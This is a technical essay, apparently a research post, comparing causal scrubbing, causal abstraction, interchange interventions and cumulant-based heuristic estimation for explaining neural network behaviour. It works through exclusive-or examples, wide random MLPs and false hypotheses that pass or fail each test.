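The appendix by Redwood Research proposes an operation that would do part of this. The *join* of two hypotheses preserves every relation that either of them preserves. Redwood wanted it for adversarial checking, so that a critic could add missing details to someone else's hypothesis. It gives two equivalent definitions:

- The join permits a swap only if both hypotheses permit it.
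- Add steps that do nothing until both hypotheses have graphs of the same shape, then let each node of the joined interpretation hold the pair of values from the two originals.

Suppose we join the hypothesis with three constant meanings to the one that uses A's value as the meaning of both A and B. The joined nodes for A and B each hold a constant and the value of A, so they permit only swaps that preserve A's value, and the estimate is 1. If we replaced the first hypothesis with any other on the same graph, every run would still output 1, because the inputs for A and B would have to agree on A's value. On a fixed graph, then, this proof has a matching hypothesis that keeps the estimate at 1 whatever we join to it.

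We can also get this protection trivially, by joining any hypothesis to one on the same graph that specifies the entire input at every node. The added hypothesis allows only swaps that change nothing, so the join gives the true average, which satisfies every proven bound. But this also removes every presumption of independence, so we are just measuring the average. A useful join would add only the relations that the proof relies on.

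The operation breaks down when the two hypotheses rewrite the network incompatibly. The output 2AB − A² is also equal to

B² − (A − B)².

A researcher could draw this version with two nodes, B² and A − B, feeding the output. Even if both have constant meanings, the estimate is 1, because B² is always 1 and A − B is always 0. To combine this hypothesis with one on the earlier graph, we need to pair up their nodes. But in the earlier graph A feeds the output directly, while here it reaches the output only as part of A − B. The hypotheses permit swaps of different things, so we can't just list the swaps that both permit.

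In a case this small, a person can translate between the two graphs by changing "A − B is always 0" in one to "A and B have the same value" in the other. Redwood has no general procedure for this translation and calls that a "pretty bad problem" because rewriting the network is so important in practice.

Redwood notes that ARC had worked on essentially the same problem without solving it. A heuristic estimator has to turn a set of arguments into one estimate, and Christiano and colleagues describe merging arguments as "very nontrivial" in general in their 2024 paper. In both approaches, merging is easy when the arguments use the same terms. In ARC's method of tracking covariances, each argument is a list of pairs of quantities, and merging two arguments means tracking every pair on either list. That resembles storing a pair of values at each node. But ARC's method still doesn't respect proofs,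 because it treats any covariance missing from both lists as zero. A proof that a square can't be negative constrains all the covariances together, and a list of pairs can't express that constraint.

### Why interchange intervention accuracy is not an estimate

Causal abstraction is further from heuristic estimation than causal scrubbing is. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures how well a network and a high-level model match, but it doesn't estimate what the network does. If a network that should add three numbers always gives a total one too high, and the high-level model makes the same mistake, IIA can be 100% while accuracy on the task is 0%.

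With causal abstraction, we can estimate a network's behaviour by using the high-level model in its place. Let f score each output between 0 and M, and let δ be the share of ordinary inputs, with no swap, on which the model and the network give different outputs. Both get the same score on all other inputs, so their average scores differ by at most Mδ. For accuracy, M is 1, so if the high-level model is right 95% of the time and disagrees with the network on 2% of inputs, the network's accuracy is between 93% and 97%.

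IIA gives the same kind of bound for behaviour *after* swaps. If IIA is 98%, the average scores of the network and the high-level model over those swaps differ by at most 0.02M. IIA is much less informative about ordinary behaviour. Three digits give 1,000 inputs and 1,000,000 ordered pairs of inputs, but only 1,000 of those pairs swap an input with itself and leave the network unchanged. An IIA of 99.9% over all pairs allows 1,000 failures, which could be exactly these 1,000 ordinary runs. The network would then disagree with the high-level model on every input. An IIA of 100% over all pairs rules this out, but for any lower score researchers also need to measure δ directly.

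Neither bound applies to the usual training loss for language models, because that loss has no maximum. The loss also depends on the probability the network assigns to the right answer, and two networks that give the same answer on every swap can assign very different probabilities to it.

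## Which nonlinear interactions can each approach credit?

A linear estimator can describe a nonlinear network, because linearity only constrains how it estimates sums, and a product of activations is just another expression to estimate.

An *interaction* here is a joint effect of several quantities that can't be written as a sum of their separate effects. An approach credits an interaction if including it in an explanation improves the explanation's score or the resulting estimate.

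### Exclusive or under causal scrubbing

Let X and Y be independent fair bits. A network stores X at node A and Y at node B, and its output node computes their exclusive or, which is also the correct label. The behaviour to be explained is the network's accuracy.

Suppose a hypothesis names X as the feature at A and leaves B unnamed. Scrubbing then replaces B's activation with the one from a random input. The replacement bit differs from Y half the time, and every difference flips the output, so accuracy is 1/2. Accuracy is also 1/2 if the hypothesis names neither bit, and 1 if it names both.

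We can't say how much of the rise from 1/2 to 1 belongs to X. If we name X first, it adds nothing and Y adds everything, and if we name Y first, the reverse is true. The credit is *joint*. Other functions of the same two bits behave differently, as the average squared error between output and label shows. (For exclusive or, this is just the error rate.)

| Function | Neither bit named | One bit named | Both named |
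|---|---|---|---|
| X + Y | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| X AND Y | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 |
| X XOR Y | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

For the sum, each bit removes an error of 1/2 whichever we name first, so we can divide the credit between them. AND falls in between, since the first bit we name removes 1/8 and the second removes 1/4.

Some attribution methods divide joint credit anyway. Shapley values, from game theory, average each bit's contribution over every order of naming, so X and Y would each get half of the rise in accuracy. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) examines a version that scores pairs, using the exclusive or of three bits. Averaging over any one bit leaves a constant 1/2, so knowing only two bits doesn't help predict the answer. Yet the Shapley interaction index gives each pair a score of +1/4 or −1/4, because it averages the pair's effect when the third bit is unknown, which is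 0, with its effect when the third bit is known, which is ±1/2. Someone who saw only the three pair scores might conclude that the network combines the bits two at a time.

Causal scrubbing avoids this mistake because it gives one score to the whole hypothesis. But the score for an incomplete hypothesis can be misleading too. A small network would probably compute exclusive or from two hidden neurons:

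ReLU(X + Y) − 2 ReLU(X + Y − 1).

The first neuron counts how many bits are 1, and the second detects when both are. If we name neither neuron, they share one random input and the average squared error is 1/2. Naming only the first raises the error to 3/2, and naming only the second raises it to 1. The loss recovered is then −200% and −100% respectively, compared with 0% for naming neither and 100% for naming both. Both claims are true, but when we name only one neuron, the two no longer share an input, so the output node can receive combinations such as "no bits are 1" together with "both bits are 1". A researcher who added correct claims one at a time would see the score fall before it rose.

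### Swaps that change the answer

Interchange interventions can test the location of each bit separately. We run the first network, which stores X at A and Y at B, on the base input (0, 1) and replace A's activation with the one from a source input where X = 1. The output should change from 1 to 0. Since B keeps its value from the base input, we don't need to know where the network stores Y. If A holds X, every such swap produces the output that the high-level model predicts. If A doesn't affect the output, only half of them do. Interchange interventions can therefore credit the location of X separately, although the high-level model must already include the rule that combines X with Y.

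Geiger and colleagues describe a resampling ablation as an interchange intervention in which the base and source inputs agree on a high-level variable. If that variable is a fair bit, half of all pairs of inputs agree on it. Causal scrubbing uses only these pairs, while causal abstraction also uses the other half, in which changing X should change the answer.

The extra swaps matter most when the data leave out some combinations. Suppose the dataset contains only (0, 1) and (1, 0). The correct answer is always 1, so a network that computes X OR Y is always right. If we scrub this network using a hypothesis that includes both bits and in which the output is labeled as their exclusive or, the hypothesis passes. Redwood Research proved a lemma that the features that reach a node together also occur together in the data, so the output node never receives two 1s.

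Interchange interventions produce all four combinations. If we put the value of X from (1, 0) into a run on (0, 1), both bits become 1, so exclusive or gives 0 but the network gives 1. The network agrees with the hypothesis on three of the four possible pairs of inputs, an accuracy of 75%. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the question we are asking. The OR network doesn't compute exclusive or, but the difference never affects its behaviour on this dataset.

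Causal abstraction can also distinguish a network that stores two bits from one that stores a count. In the version with two ReLU neurons, the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same hidden state. No alignment map can recover X from that state, which rules out the hypothesis that the hidden layer stores X and Y separately.

Neither kind of swap can show which arithmetic a network uses to combine two quantities. For example, a network can multiply two positive numbers directly, or add their logarithms and exponentiate the result. A hypothesis with the numbers at its nodes and one with their logarithms permit the same swaps and predict the same outputs, because each number determines its logarithm and vice versa. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) discusses a similar pair of interpretations, which have the same input-output behaviour but different internal steps. Both interpretations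 get perfect scores from causal scrubbing, and interchange intervention accuracy can't distinguish them. The paper's axioms can distinguish them, provided that the functions translating between activations and the interpretation's values are linear.

### Exclusive or as an estimate

As the earlier example showed, linearity and respect for proofs allow any estimate from 0 to 1 for the exclusive or of two bits, X + Y − 2XY. The presumption of independence sets the estimate to 1/2, which is correct if the bits are independent and fair.

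Estimating accuracy requires a link between the network's output O and the label L, which are both bits. They agree when

1 − O − L + 2OL

equals 1. If we presume that O and L are unrelated and estimate each at 1/2, the estimate is 1/2, the same as scrubbing gives when we name nothing. A proof that O = L also proves that OL = O, and the expression then reduces to 1 whatever the estimate of O is. This argument credits the whole interaction in one step, without dividing it between X and Y.

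The presumption can also go wrong at an exclusive-or gate. Christiano and colleagues give a circuit with three input bits that ends in the exclusive or of two AND gates. Treating every gate's inputs as independent gives each AND gate a probability of 3/8 of being 1, and gives the output a probability of 30/64, or about 0.47. The true value is 1/4, because the AND gates share an input and usually agree. If 3/8 is right for both gates, their product must average 1/4 instead of 9/64, a covariance of 7/64. An argument that points out this one covariance corrects the estimate:

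3/8 + 3/8 − 2(9/64 + 7/64) = 1/4.

### Three signs

A covariance was enough to find the average output of an exclusive-or gate. It can't capture how the gate's output depends on its inputs. To see why, write the bit 0 as +1 and the bit 1 as −1, so that exclusive or becomes multiplication. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent random signs and let x₃ = x₁x₂. Four combinations are equally likely:

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₁x₂x₃ |
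|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | 1 |

Each sign averages 0, and any two columns contain all four pairs of signs equally often. Every pairwise covariance is therefore 0, even though any two signs determine the third.

The third cumulant measures what is left of the average of a product after we subtract everything that means and covariances explain:

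κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z] − Cov(X, Y)E[Z] − Cov(X, Z)E[Y] − Cov(Y, Z)E[X].

For the three signs, every term after the first is 0, so the third cumulant is 1. An estimator that tracks only means and covariances sets this cumulant to 0, so it estimates the average of x₁x₂x₃ as 0. An estimator that tracks third cumulants gets the correct value of 1.

Christiano and colleagues call the default assumption "no n-way interactions". It extends the presumption of independence to larger groups of variables, and for three variables it amounts to treating them as jointly Gaussian. A Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with the same means and covariances, and its third and higher cumulants are 0.

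The accuracy of the exclusive-or network has the same structure. If x₁ and x₂ are the two stored bits and x₃ is the label, then x₁x₂x₃ is 1 when the network is right and −1 when it is wrong. When scrubbed accuracy rises from 1/2 to 1, the average of this product rises from 0 to 1.

An estimator can derive the third cumulant from the circuit. When one quantity is the product of two others, covariance propagation uses the rule

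Cov(x₁x₂, x₁) = Cov(x₁, x₁)E[x₂] + Cov(x₂, x₁)E[x₁],

which gives 0 here because both means are 0. The corresponding rule for the third cumulant is, leaving out terms that contain a mean,

κ(x₁x₂, x₁, x₂) = κ(x₁, x₂, x₁, x₂) + Var(x₁)Var(x₂) + Cov(x₁, x₂)².

For independent signs, the first and last terms are 0 and the middle term is 1 × 1. Multiplying two independent quantities therefore creates a three-way interaction from their variances.

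The same pattern exists at every size. If n signs always multiply to 1 and are otherwise random, any n − 1 of them are independent, so all the joint cumulants of smaller groups of distinct signs are 0. The cumulant of the whole group is 1. Tracking every cumulant up to order n would take a lot of computation, but an argument can include only the groups that matter. In the version by Christiano and colleagues, the running time grows roughly with the square of the number of groups included. For large groups, this can reduce the running time from exponential to polynomial.

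The order of cumulant an estimator needs can differ from the number of quantities involved. Suppose A, B, C and D have mean 0, Cov(A, B) = Cov(C, D) = 1, and no other relations. The average of ABCD is then 1, and an estimator can compute this from covariances alone because the product splits into two independent pairs. Conversely, let z be a standard Gaussian variable and w = z² − 1. Their covariance is 0, although z determines w. The relation first appears in the third-order cumulant κ(z, z, w), which is 2.

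### How cumulant propagation works

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, apply this idea to multilayer perceptrons. These are simple networks that alternate between multiplying by a matrix of weights and applying an activation function to each neuron. Given the weights of a particular network, the algorithm estimates its average output over Gaussian inputs without running any input through it:

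1. **Describe the inputs.** Each input has mean 0 and variance 1, and all other cumulants are 0.
2. **Multiply by the weights.** If the activations have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, multiplying them by W gives mean Wμ and covariance matrix WΣWᵀ. Third cumulants change in the same way, with three copies of W. This step is exact if the earlier cumulants were.
3. **Expand the activation function.** For each neuron, write the function as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which are 1, t, t² − 1, t³ − 3t and so on for a standard Gaussian variable t. The expansion uses a Gaussian with that neuron's own mean and variance.
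4. **Compute the new cumulants.** Combine the coefficients of the expansion with the cumulants from step 2, and drop the smaller terms.
5. **Repeat for each layer.** At the output, return the first cumulant, which is the mean.

Hermite polynomials suit this purpose because stopping the expansion early gives the best approximation of that degree, measured by squared error under the Gaussian. For a neuron with mean 0 and variance 1, ReLU becomes

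ReLU(z) = 0.40 + 0.50z + 0.20(z² − 1) + …

If two such neurons are jointly Gaussian with covariance ρ, the covariance of their outputs is

0.25ρ + 0.08ρ² + …

With ρ = 0.1, the first term is 0.025 and the exact value is about 0.0258, so the first term is enough for most purposes. In a wide random network, the covariance of two different neurons is typically around 1/√n, where n is the width, so the later terms shrink quickly as the network gets wider.

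The approximation fails for a neuron paired with itself. In that case ρ is the variance, which is 1 at any width, and the first term gives 0.25 when the true variance of the output is 0.34. Wu and colleagues therefore also expand powers of the activation function. In the simplest case, they calculate the mean of ReLU(z)² directly and subtract the square of the mean of ReLU(z), which gives the exact variance when z is Gaussian. They call the general version *power cumulants*. When they removed power cumulants and a smaller correction described below, the error no longer fell as the width increased.

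Interactions between three neurons enter at step 4. Let c₁ be a neuron's coefficient on z and c₂ its coefficient on z² − 1 before dividing by 2, and suppose for simplicity that all three neurons have the same coefficients. The leading terms of the third cumulant of their outputs are

c₁³κ(z₁, z₂, z₃) + c₂c₁²[Cov(z₁, z₂)Cov(z₁, z₃) + Cov(z₁, z₂)Cov(z₂, z₃) + Cov(z₁, z₃)Cov(z₂, z₃)].

The first term passes on an existing interaction, while the others create one from covariances. Those other terms vanish if c₂ is 0, as it is for a linear function. The curvature of the activation function therefore creates interactions, as the product gate does in the example with three signs.

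### What each order keeps

The user chooses K, the highest order of cumulant to track, and the algorithm treats almost all higher-order cumulants as 0. When K is odd, it also keeps one number that summarises the cumulants of order K + 1. For K = 1, this is the sum of the neurons' variances. The table gives the leading term in the number of operations for a ReLU network with L hidden layers of width n.

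| K | What it adds | Groups of distinct neurons at width 256 | Basic cost | Factorised cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Means | 256 | 4n²L | Same |
| 2 | Covariances | 32,640 pairs | 7n³L | Same |
| 3 | Third cumulants | 2,763,520 triples | (7/3)n⁴L | 30n³L² |
| 4 | Fourth cumulants | 174,792,640 groups of four | (5/4)n⁵L | 24n⁴L² |

Each extra order multiplies the basic operation count by a factor proportional to the width. From K = 3 upwards, Wu and colleagues can store the highest-order cumulants in a factorised form that takes n times less space and gives the same answer. For four hidden layers of width 256, this cuts the leading term for K = 3 from about 40 billion operations to 8 billion. The saving shrinks in deeper networks because the operation count for the factorised form grows with L².

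The algorithm can credit the relation between the three signs with K = 3 but not with K = 2. Even with K = 3, it would miss the relation between four signs if the fourth were the product of three independent ones.

Wu and colleagues justify dropping the higher orders by proving that their effect is small on average in wide networks with random weights. The proof does not cover trained networks, where a few neurons may interact strongly at high order because this helps with the task. They suggest treating trained weights as a structured part plus a random part, and expect that finding the structure will require access to the training process.

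How much structure training adds seems to depend on the task. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) studies networks with layers built from logical operations. On a parity task, the share of units that combined two operands jumped from almost 0 to about 0.48 when the networks suddenly began to generalise. In a language model with the same kind of layer, the corresponding signal in the first layer faded during training. Low-order statistics may therefore describe some trained networks much better than others, though the study didn't measure cumulants.

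### Interactions spread over many neurons

The approaches also differ in what they credit. Causal scrubbing scores a set of nodes with named features. Causal abstraction scores a set of variables and the map that locates them, while a heuristic estimator uses a list of joint statistics. All of these can become unwieldy when a network spreads an interaction over many components.

Suppose 100 neurons each hold a copy of the sign x₁, another 100 each hold a copy of x₂, and the network multiplies the average of the first group by the average of the second. The label is x₁x₂, and the behaviour is the average product of the output and the label, which is 1.

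If a causal scrubbing hypothesis includes a share p of the neurons in the first group and a share q of those in the second, the scrubbed score is pq, because the remaining neurons all take their values from one random input. Including 90% of both groups gives 0.81, and including all of one group and none of the other gives 0. Each neuron in a group adds the same amount to the score, so credit can be divided within the group. That amount depends on how much of the other group is included, so credit between the groups is joint.

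An estimator that works with individual neurons needs 10,000 third cumulants, one for each triple of the label and two neurons from different groups. Each cumulant equals 1 and contributes 1/10,000 of the answer. An argument that includes 8,100 of them gives an estimate of 0.81, the same as scrubbing gives when 90 neurons are named in each group. The estimator can credit each triple separately, but each cumulant is a joint statistic, and 100 of them would recover only 1% of the interaction.

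Interchange intervention accuracy behaves differently if we count only the sign of the output. Suppose we claim that k of the first 100 neurons hold x₁ and swap only those. Accuracy is 50% if k is below 50, because the remaining neurons still determine the sign, and 100% if k is above 50. Any 51 of the 100 neurons therefore pass as the complete location of x₁. The jump comes from the way we score the output, and scrubbing would also show it if we measured behaviour by accuracy.

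Combining each group into a single quantity solves the problem for all three approaches. In causal scrubbing, we rewrite the graph with one node for each group's average. In causal abstraction, a rotation can give each group its own coordinate. A nonlinear alignment map could be too powerful and perform the multiplication itself. For the estimator, cumulants are linear in each argument, so the 10,000 small contributions add up to the third cumulant of the two averages and the label, and this cumulant equals 1.

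*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* shows that testing only single units can make an important feature look unimportant. Ablating the output of one unit that separated function words from content words changed the model's next-token loss by less than 0.001 nats. Removing the whole direction for that distinction from the first layer's output increased the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction of equal size.

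Finding the right units is harder when nobody knows them in advance. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes ACDC, a method that tries removing connections from a network's graph one at a time and leaves them out if the score doesn't get much worse. This works well for exclusive or, because removing either bit visibly worsens the score, whereas adding bits one at a time would show no gain until both were present. It works less well for redundant neurons, because the first copies it tests look dispensable and the result depends on which ones it removes. The paper also notes that full causal scrubbing becomes impractical for somewhat complicated hypotheses, because every path in the treeified graph requires part of a run of the network. A computation that passes through 4 layers of 8 components, with each component connected to every component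 in the next layer, has 4,096 paths.

An estimator can also miss an interaction made up of many weak relations, each too small to seem worth listing. Suppose 256 activations each have variance 1 and every pair has a covariance of 0.01. The variance of their sum is 256 from the individual variances plus about 653 from the covariances. An argument that lists 1,000 of the 32,640 pairs accounts for only 20 of that 653. In a random network, small covariances like these have mixed signs and largely cancel, so leaving them out does little harm. If training gives them the same sign, the estimator has to track all of them or find a direction that combines them.

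## Which false hypotheses pass the intervention tests?

Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions both accept some false hypotheses, but not always the same ones. In *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023) looked for cases where the two tests disagree and compared both with a third, *locally consistent abstraction*, which Jenner had proposed earlier.

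### Checking one step at a time

Locally consistent abstraction uses an explicit alignment map and checks each step of the computation separately. Take the adding network that stores x + y at L1 as 2(x + y) + 1. On the input (1, 3, 5), there are two ways to get from x and y to the high-level variable S:

- Let the network compute L1 = 9, then translate 9 into S = 4.
- Give x and y to the high-level model, which computes S = 1 + 3 = 4.

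The hypothesis passes if the two routes agree at every node. In symbols,

τ(f_L(a)) = f_H(τ(a)),

where a stands for the activations that feed a node, f_L is the network's step, f_H is the matching step in the high-level model, and τ is the alignment map. Full causal abstraction compares the same two routes, but it follows each intervention through the whole network. Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions look only at the final output.

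Researchers can learn the maps from data, and a hypothesis passes if any set of maps works. The only restriction is that the map for outputs must leave them unchanged. Otherwise, a map that sent every output to the same value would let a hypothesis pass without explaining anything.

An exact causal abstraction also passes the local test and the interchange test. Jenner and colleagues thought these were the only cases where passing one test guarantees passing another, though they hadn't written out a counterexample for every other pair.

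| Hypothesis | Causal scrubbing | Interchange interventions | Local consistency | Full causal abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every node carries the whole input | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Adds an invented circuit that doesn't affect the output | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Leaves out one of two identical circuits | Rejects | Rejects | Often accepts | Rejects |
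| Gives five identical nodes different roles | Rejects | Rejects, unless limited to one swap at a time | Rejects | Rejects |
| Makes errors that cancel on average | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Repeats a chaotic computation with less precision | Rejects | Rejects | Finds a small error | Rejects |

### Empty, invented and missing circuits

The hypothesis in the top row has a node for every node of the network, and each one stores everything it receives. Scrubbing then allows only swaps that change nothing, so the hypothesis passes the test on any network. Counting its nodes would also make it look very specific.

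Interchange interventions reject this hypothesis because its output for (1, 3, 5) is the list (1, 3, 5), while the network's is 9. A final node that adds up the numbers would correct this output, but it would also need a rule for combining two different lists. If we take L1 from (4, 5, 6) and L2 from (1, 3, 5), the lists add up to 15 and 9, but the left-first circuit outputs 14. To predict 14, the rule has to take x and y from L1 and z from L2, which makes the repaired hypothesis a more complicated version of the left-first one.

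Suppose that the left-first circuit also stores y at a location L3, which later layers ignore. A hypothesis describes L1 and L2 correctly but wrongly claims that L3 holds x × y, which the hypothesis's output node multiplies by zero. This hypothesis passes both output-only tests. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* points out that interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) checks only the high-level model's output, not its variables, mechanisms or graph.

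The local test rejects the invented product. The inputs (1, 3, 5) and (2, 3, 5) both put 3 at L3, but their products are 3 and 6, so no map can recover the product from L3. If L3 held both x and y, the invented product could pass, because a map could do the multiplication itself, much as alignment maps did for random networks. Jenner and colleagues suggest that a preference for simpler explanations might rule out invented circuits, but they don't know whether it would close the whole gap between the output-only tests and causal abstraction.

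The local test has the opposite weakness when a network contains duplicates. Suppose a network computes the total twice, as T1 and T2, and outputs their average, but a hypothesis includes only T1. If we take T1 from (4, 5, 6) during a run on (1, 3, 5), the hypothesis predicts 15 but the network outputs (15 + 9)/2 = 12. Scrubbing would also change the output, because it would resample T2. But if the local test takes all of a node's inputs from the same run, T1 and T2 are always equal, so their average is T1 and the hypothesis passes. Drawing T1 and T2 from separate runs would expose the omission.

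Jenner isn't sure we should reject this hypothesis. If we only care about how the network behaves on real inputs, it's unclear how the second copy matters, because T1 already determines the output. But someone who plans to edit the network's activations needs to know about T2.

Local error also doesn't measure how small mistakes build up over many steps. Jenner and colleagues imagine a network that simulates a double pendulum with 64-bit numbers, and a hypothesis that describes the same simulation with 32-bit numbers. Each step is almost exactly right, so the local error is small. But the motion is chaotic, so rounding differences grow until the final positions are unrelated, and the hypothesis scores as completely wrong on both output tests.

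Treeification makes causal scrubbing stricter than the other tests in one respect. Suppose component B feeds both C and the output node, and C also reads the input directly. On the ordinary graph, the output can depend on at most two different inputs. The treeified graph has a separate copy of B for each path, so its output can depend on three different inputs. A hypothesis that fails only on such three-input mixtures passes the other tests but fails causal scrubbing.

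Jenner wasn't convinced that it is safest to accept a hypothesis only if it passes every test, because stricter tests require larger explanations and nobody knows how much they help to predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Strictness can even be a disadvantage, for example in anomaly detection, where we want an explanation of normal behaviour that stops working when a different mechanism takes over.

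### Five votes

Early versions of interchange interventions swapped only one high-level variable at a time. Jenner and colleagues constructed a network that shows why this isn't enough. It has five identical nodes, each of which checks whether a number is between 5 and 10, and it outputs the majority answer. The false hypothesis gives the nodes different jobs:

- Two nodes check whether the number is at least 5.
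- Two nodes check whether it is at most 10.
- One node checks both conditions.
- The output is true if at least four of the five checks succeed.

Without swaps, the hypothesis gives the right output for every number. It also passes the test with any single swap. If the original number is in range, four checks still succeed, and if it isn't, at least two still fail. The network's majority doesn't change either.

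Swapping two nodes at once reveals the difference. If the input is 7 and both "at least 5" nodes take their values from a run on 1, the hypothesis has three successful checks and predicts false, while the network has three votes for true and outputs true.

Causal scrubbing rejects the hypothesis too. Let the dataset be 1, 7 and 18, each equally likely, so that the network outputs true a third of the time. On 1 and 18, the allowed swaps always leave at least three nodes false, so the output stays false. On 7, the hypothesis allows replacing each "at least 5" node with its value on 7 or 18, and each "at most 10" node with its value on 1 or 7. Each of these four nodes is then independently true with probability 1/2, while the fifth stays true. The output is true if at least two of the four are true, which happens with probability 11/16. The scrubbed expectation is (1/3)(11/16) = 11/48, or about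 0.23, compared with 0.33 for the original network.

The score for interchange interventions depends on how many nodes we usually swap. Suppose we draw the original number and a source number at random from the dataset, and swap each node with probability p. The share of runs in which the network and hypothesis disagree is

(14/9)p²(1 − p)².

IIA is therefore 98.7% when p = 0.1 but 90.3% when p = 0.5. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses the same two values of p to argue that the choice of swaps is part of the claim being tested, so researchers should state that choice along with the score.

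Asiaee also shows how to look for failures without biasing the score. After finding a failure, researchers can sample similar swaps more often and give each one less weight, so that the weighted average still estimates the original quantity. The confidence intervals remain valid even if researchers check the results repeatedly and stop at any time. The method estimates the average reliably, but it doesn't help when a false hypothesis has a perfect average, as the invented product does.

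### Guessing a hash

A false hypothesis can also make a network look better than it is. Redwood Research's example is a game in which the network is given a number and has to guess the last bit of its hash, a scrambled code that the network can't compute. Half of the games are easy and half are hard.

| Mode | Correct guess | Wrong guess | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Hard | 10 | −20 | 0 |

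A random guess earns 0.5 on average in an easy game and −5 in a hard one. The best strategy is to guess in easy games and answer "I don't know" in hard ones, for an average of 0.25.

The false hypothesis is that the network gives its usual guess in easy games and the *correct* bit in hard ones. The interpretation graph has a single node for the answer, so scrubbing replaces each game with a random one for which the hypothesis predicts the same answer. Half the replacements are easy games and half are hard.

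1. In a hard game whose correct answer is 1, half of the replacements are hard games, in which the network answers "I don't know" and earns 0.
2. The other half are easy games in which the network guessed 1. That answer is correct for the original hard game and earns 10, so hard games now average 5.
3. In an easy game, half of the replacements give "I don't know" and half give the network's original guess. The average falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

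The scrubbed average is (5 + 0.25)/2 = 2.625, more than ten times the real one. If we shuffle the network's answers among the games, the average is −1.125, so the share of loss recovered is 3.75/1.375, or 273%.

The hypothesis computes the hash, which the network never does, and scrubbing uses it to pick replacements that happen to contain the right answer. An interchange test would reject the hypothesis because it compares the hypothesis's output with the network's, and the two differ in every hard game.

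A score of 273% would make most researchers suspicious. The greater danger is a hypothesis that combines an error like this with an omission that lowers the score. If the hypothesis that scored 273% also left out a skill worth 2.375 points, the average would be exactly 0.25.

### When ignoring a correlation helps

Networks often contain parts that make them worse on some inputs. Redwood Research describes a network that relies on a rule of thumb and has other circuits that suppress the rule where it doesn't apply. On a dataset where the rule always applies, these circuits only hurt performance. Similarly, when GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence with the right name, some of its attention heads suppress the name that other heads promote.

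Suppose the main circuit gives the right name a lead of 3 points, a helper circuit adds 1, and the inhibitory heads subtract 1, so the total lead is 3. A hypothesis that includes only the main circuit lets us resample the other two, which then act on names from other prompts. If those names aren't candidates in this prompt, the total lead is still 3, so the hypothesis gets a perfect score despite missing two circuits.

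Resampling can also shrink random errors. Redwood's example has one neuron that handles two features, x₁ and x₂, which are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The target is ax₁² + bx₂², and the network computes

(cx₁ + dx₂)² + e = c²x₁² + d²x₂² + 2cdx₁x₂ + e.

The term 2cdx₁x₂ is interference between the features. If a = b = c = d = 1 and e = 0, the network's error is 2x₁x₂ and its mean squared error is 4. If we treat the interference as noise and take its value from a random input, the mean squared error is still 4. This explains the loss well, because the interference does cause the network's error.

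But we can also write the interference as x₁x₂ + x₁x₂ and draw the two halves from different inputs. The independent halves partly cancel, so the mean squared error falls to 2. Splitting the term into k equal parts reduces the error to 4/k, so we can make it as small as we like without changing the network. Unnamed parts that feed the same node would share one random input and avoid this problem, but we can separate them by giving each a constant meaning.

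Similarly, in Redwood's parenthesis experiment, the loss fell from 0.97 to 0.69 when the researchers split the input to head 2.1 at each position into several terms and sampled them separately, even though this made the hypothesis more specific. They concluded that the improvement wasn't justified.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* defends mean ablation partly by arguing that unnatural activations should harm a network's performance much more often than they improve it. That is plausible for arbitrary disturbances, but in the cases above resampling removes something that was harming performance, so we should expect the score to rise.

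Causal scrubbing also can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, and neither can interchange interventions, because they take their values from the same data. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) formalizes this limit by defining *interchange abstraction*, a weaker form of constructive abstraction restricted to states that come from the network's own inputs.

The features don't have to agree on every input. Let A and B be fair bits that agree on 95% of inputs, and suppose the correct answer is A. If the hypothesis names B, scrubbing swaps inputs with the same B, and the network is still right with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%. Shuffling would give 50%, so the hypothesis recovers 81% of the network's accuracy above that baseline. IIA is even higher, at 95%.

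### Errors that cancel

In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) tested causal scrubbing on small hand-built graphs, where they knew the right answer. In their first experiment, a graph added four digits in a fixed order, and each of 24 hypotheses specified a different order. The loss was 0 for the correct hypothesis and 68.2 for shuffled labels, and it rose with the number of steps a hypothesis got wrong. Swapping the two digits in the first addition correctly left the loss unchanged.

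As expected, a hypothesis with a single step also had a loss of 0 on a graph that compares two numbers in several steps. A commenter added that scrubbing can still distinguish quicksort from merge sort if the hypothesis represents quicksort's steps as separate nodes.

Other hypotheses passed even though they predicted different outputs from the network's. In one example, the input is two random bits, the label is their exclusive or, and the network returns the first bit. The hypothesis is that it returns the second. The loss is 0.5 both before and after scrubbing, because scrubbing raises the loss when the second bit is 0 and lowers it by the same amount when the second bit is 1. Scheurer and colleagues count this as 100% of the loss recovered, but shuffled labels also give a loss of 0.5, so the formula for the percentage recovered gives 0/0.

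Their other example doesn't have this problem. The input is a list of digits followed by either 1 or −1, and the label is the sum of the whole list. The network outputs the sum plus 2, so its absolute error is always 2. The hypothesis is that the last number doesn't matter. Resampling it has these effects:

| Original last number | Replacement | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 |
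| −1 | 1 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 |

All four cases are equally common, so the average error is still 2. Shuffled labels give an error of 6, and the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss.

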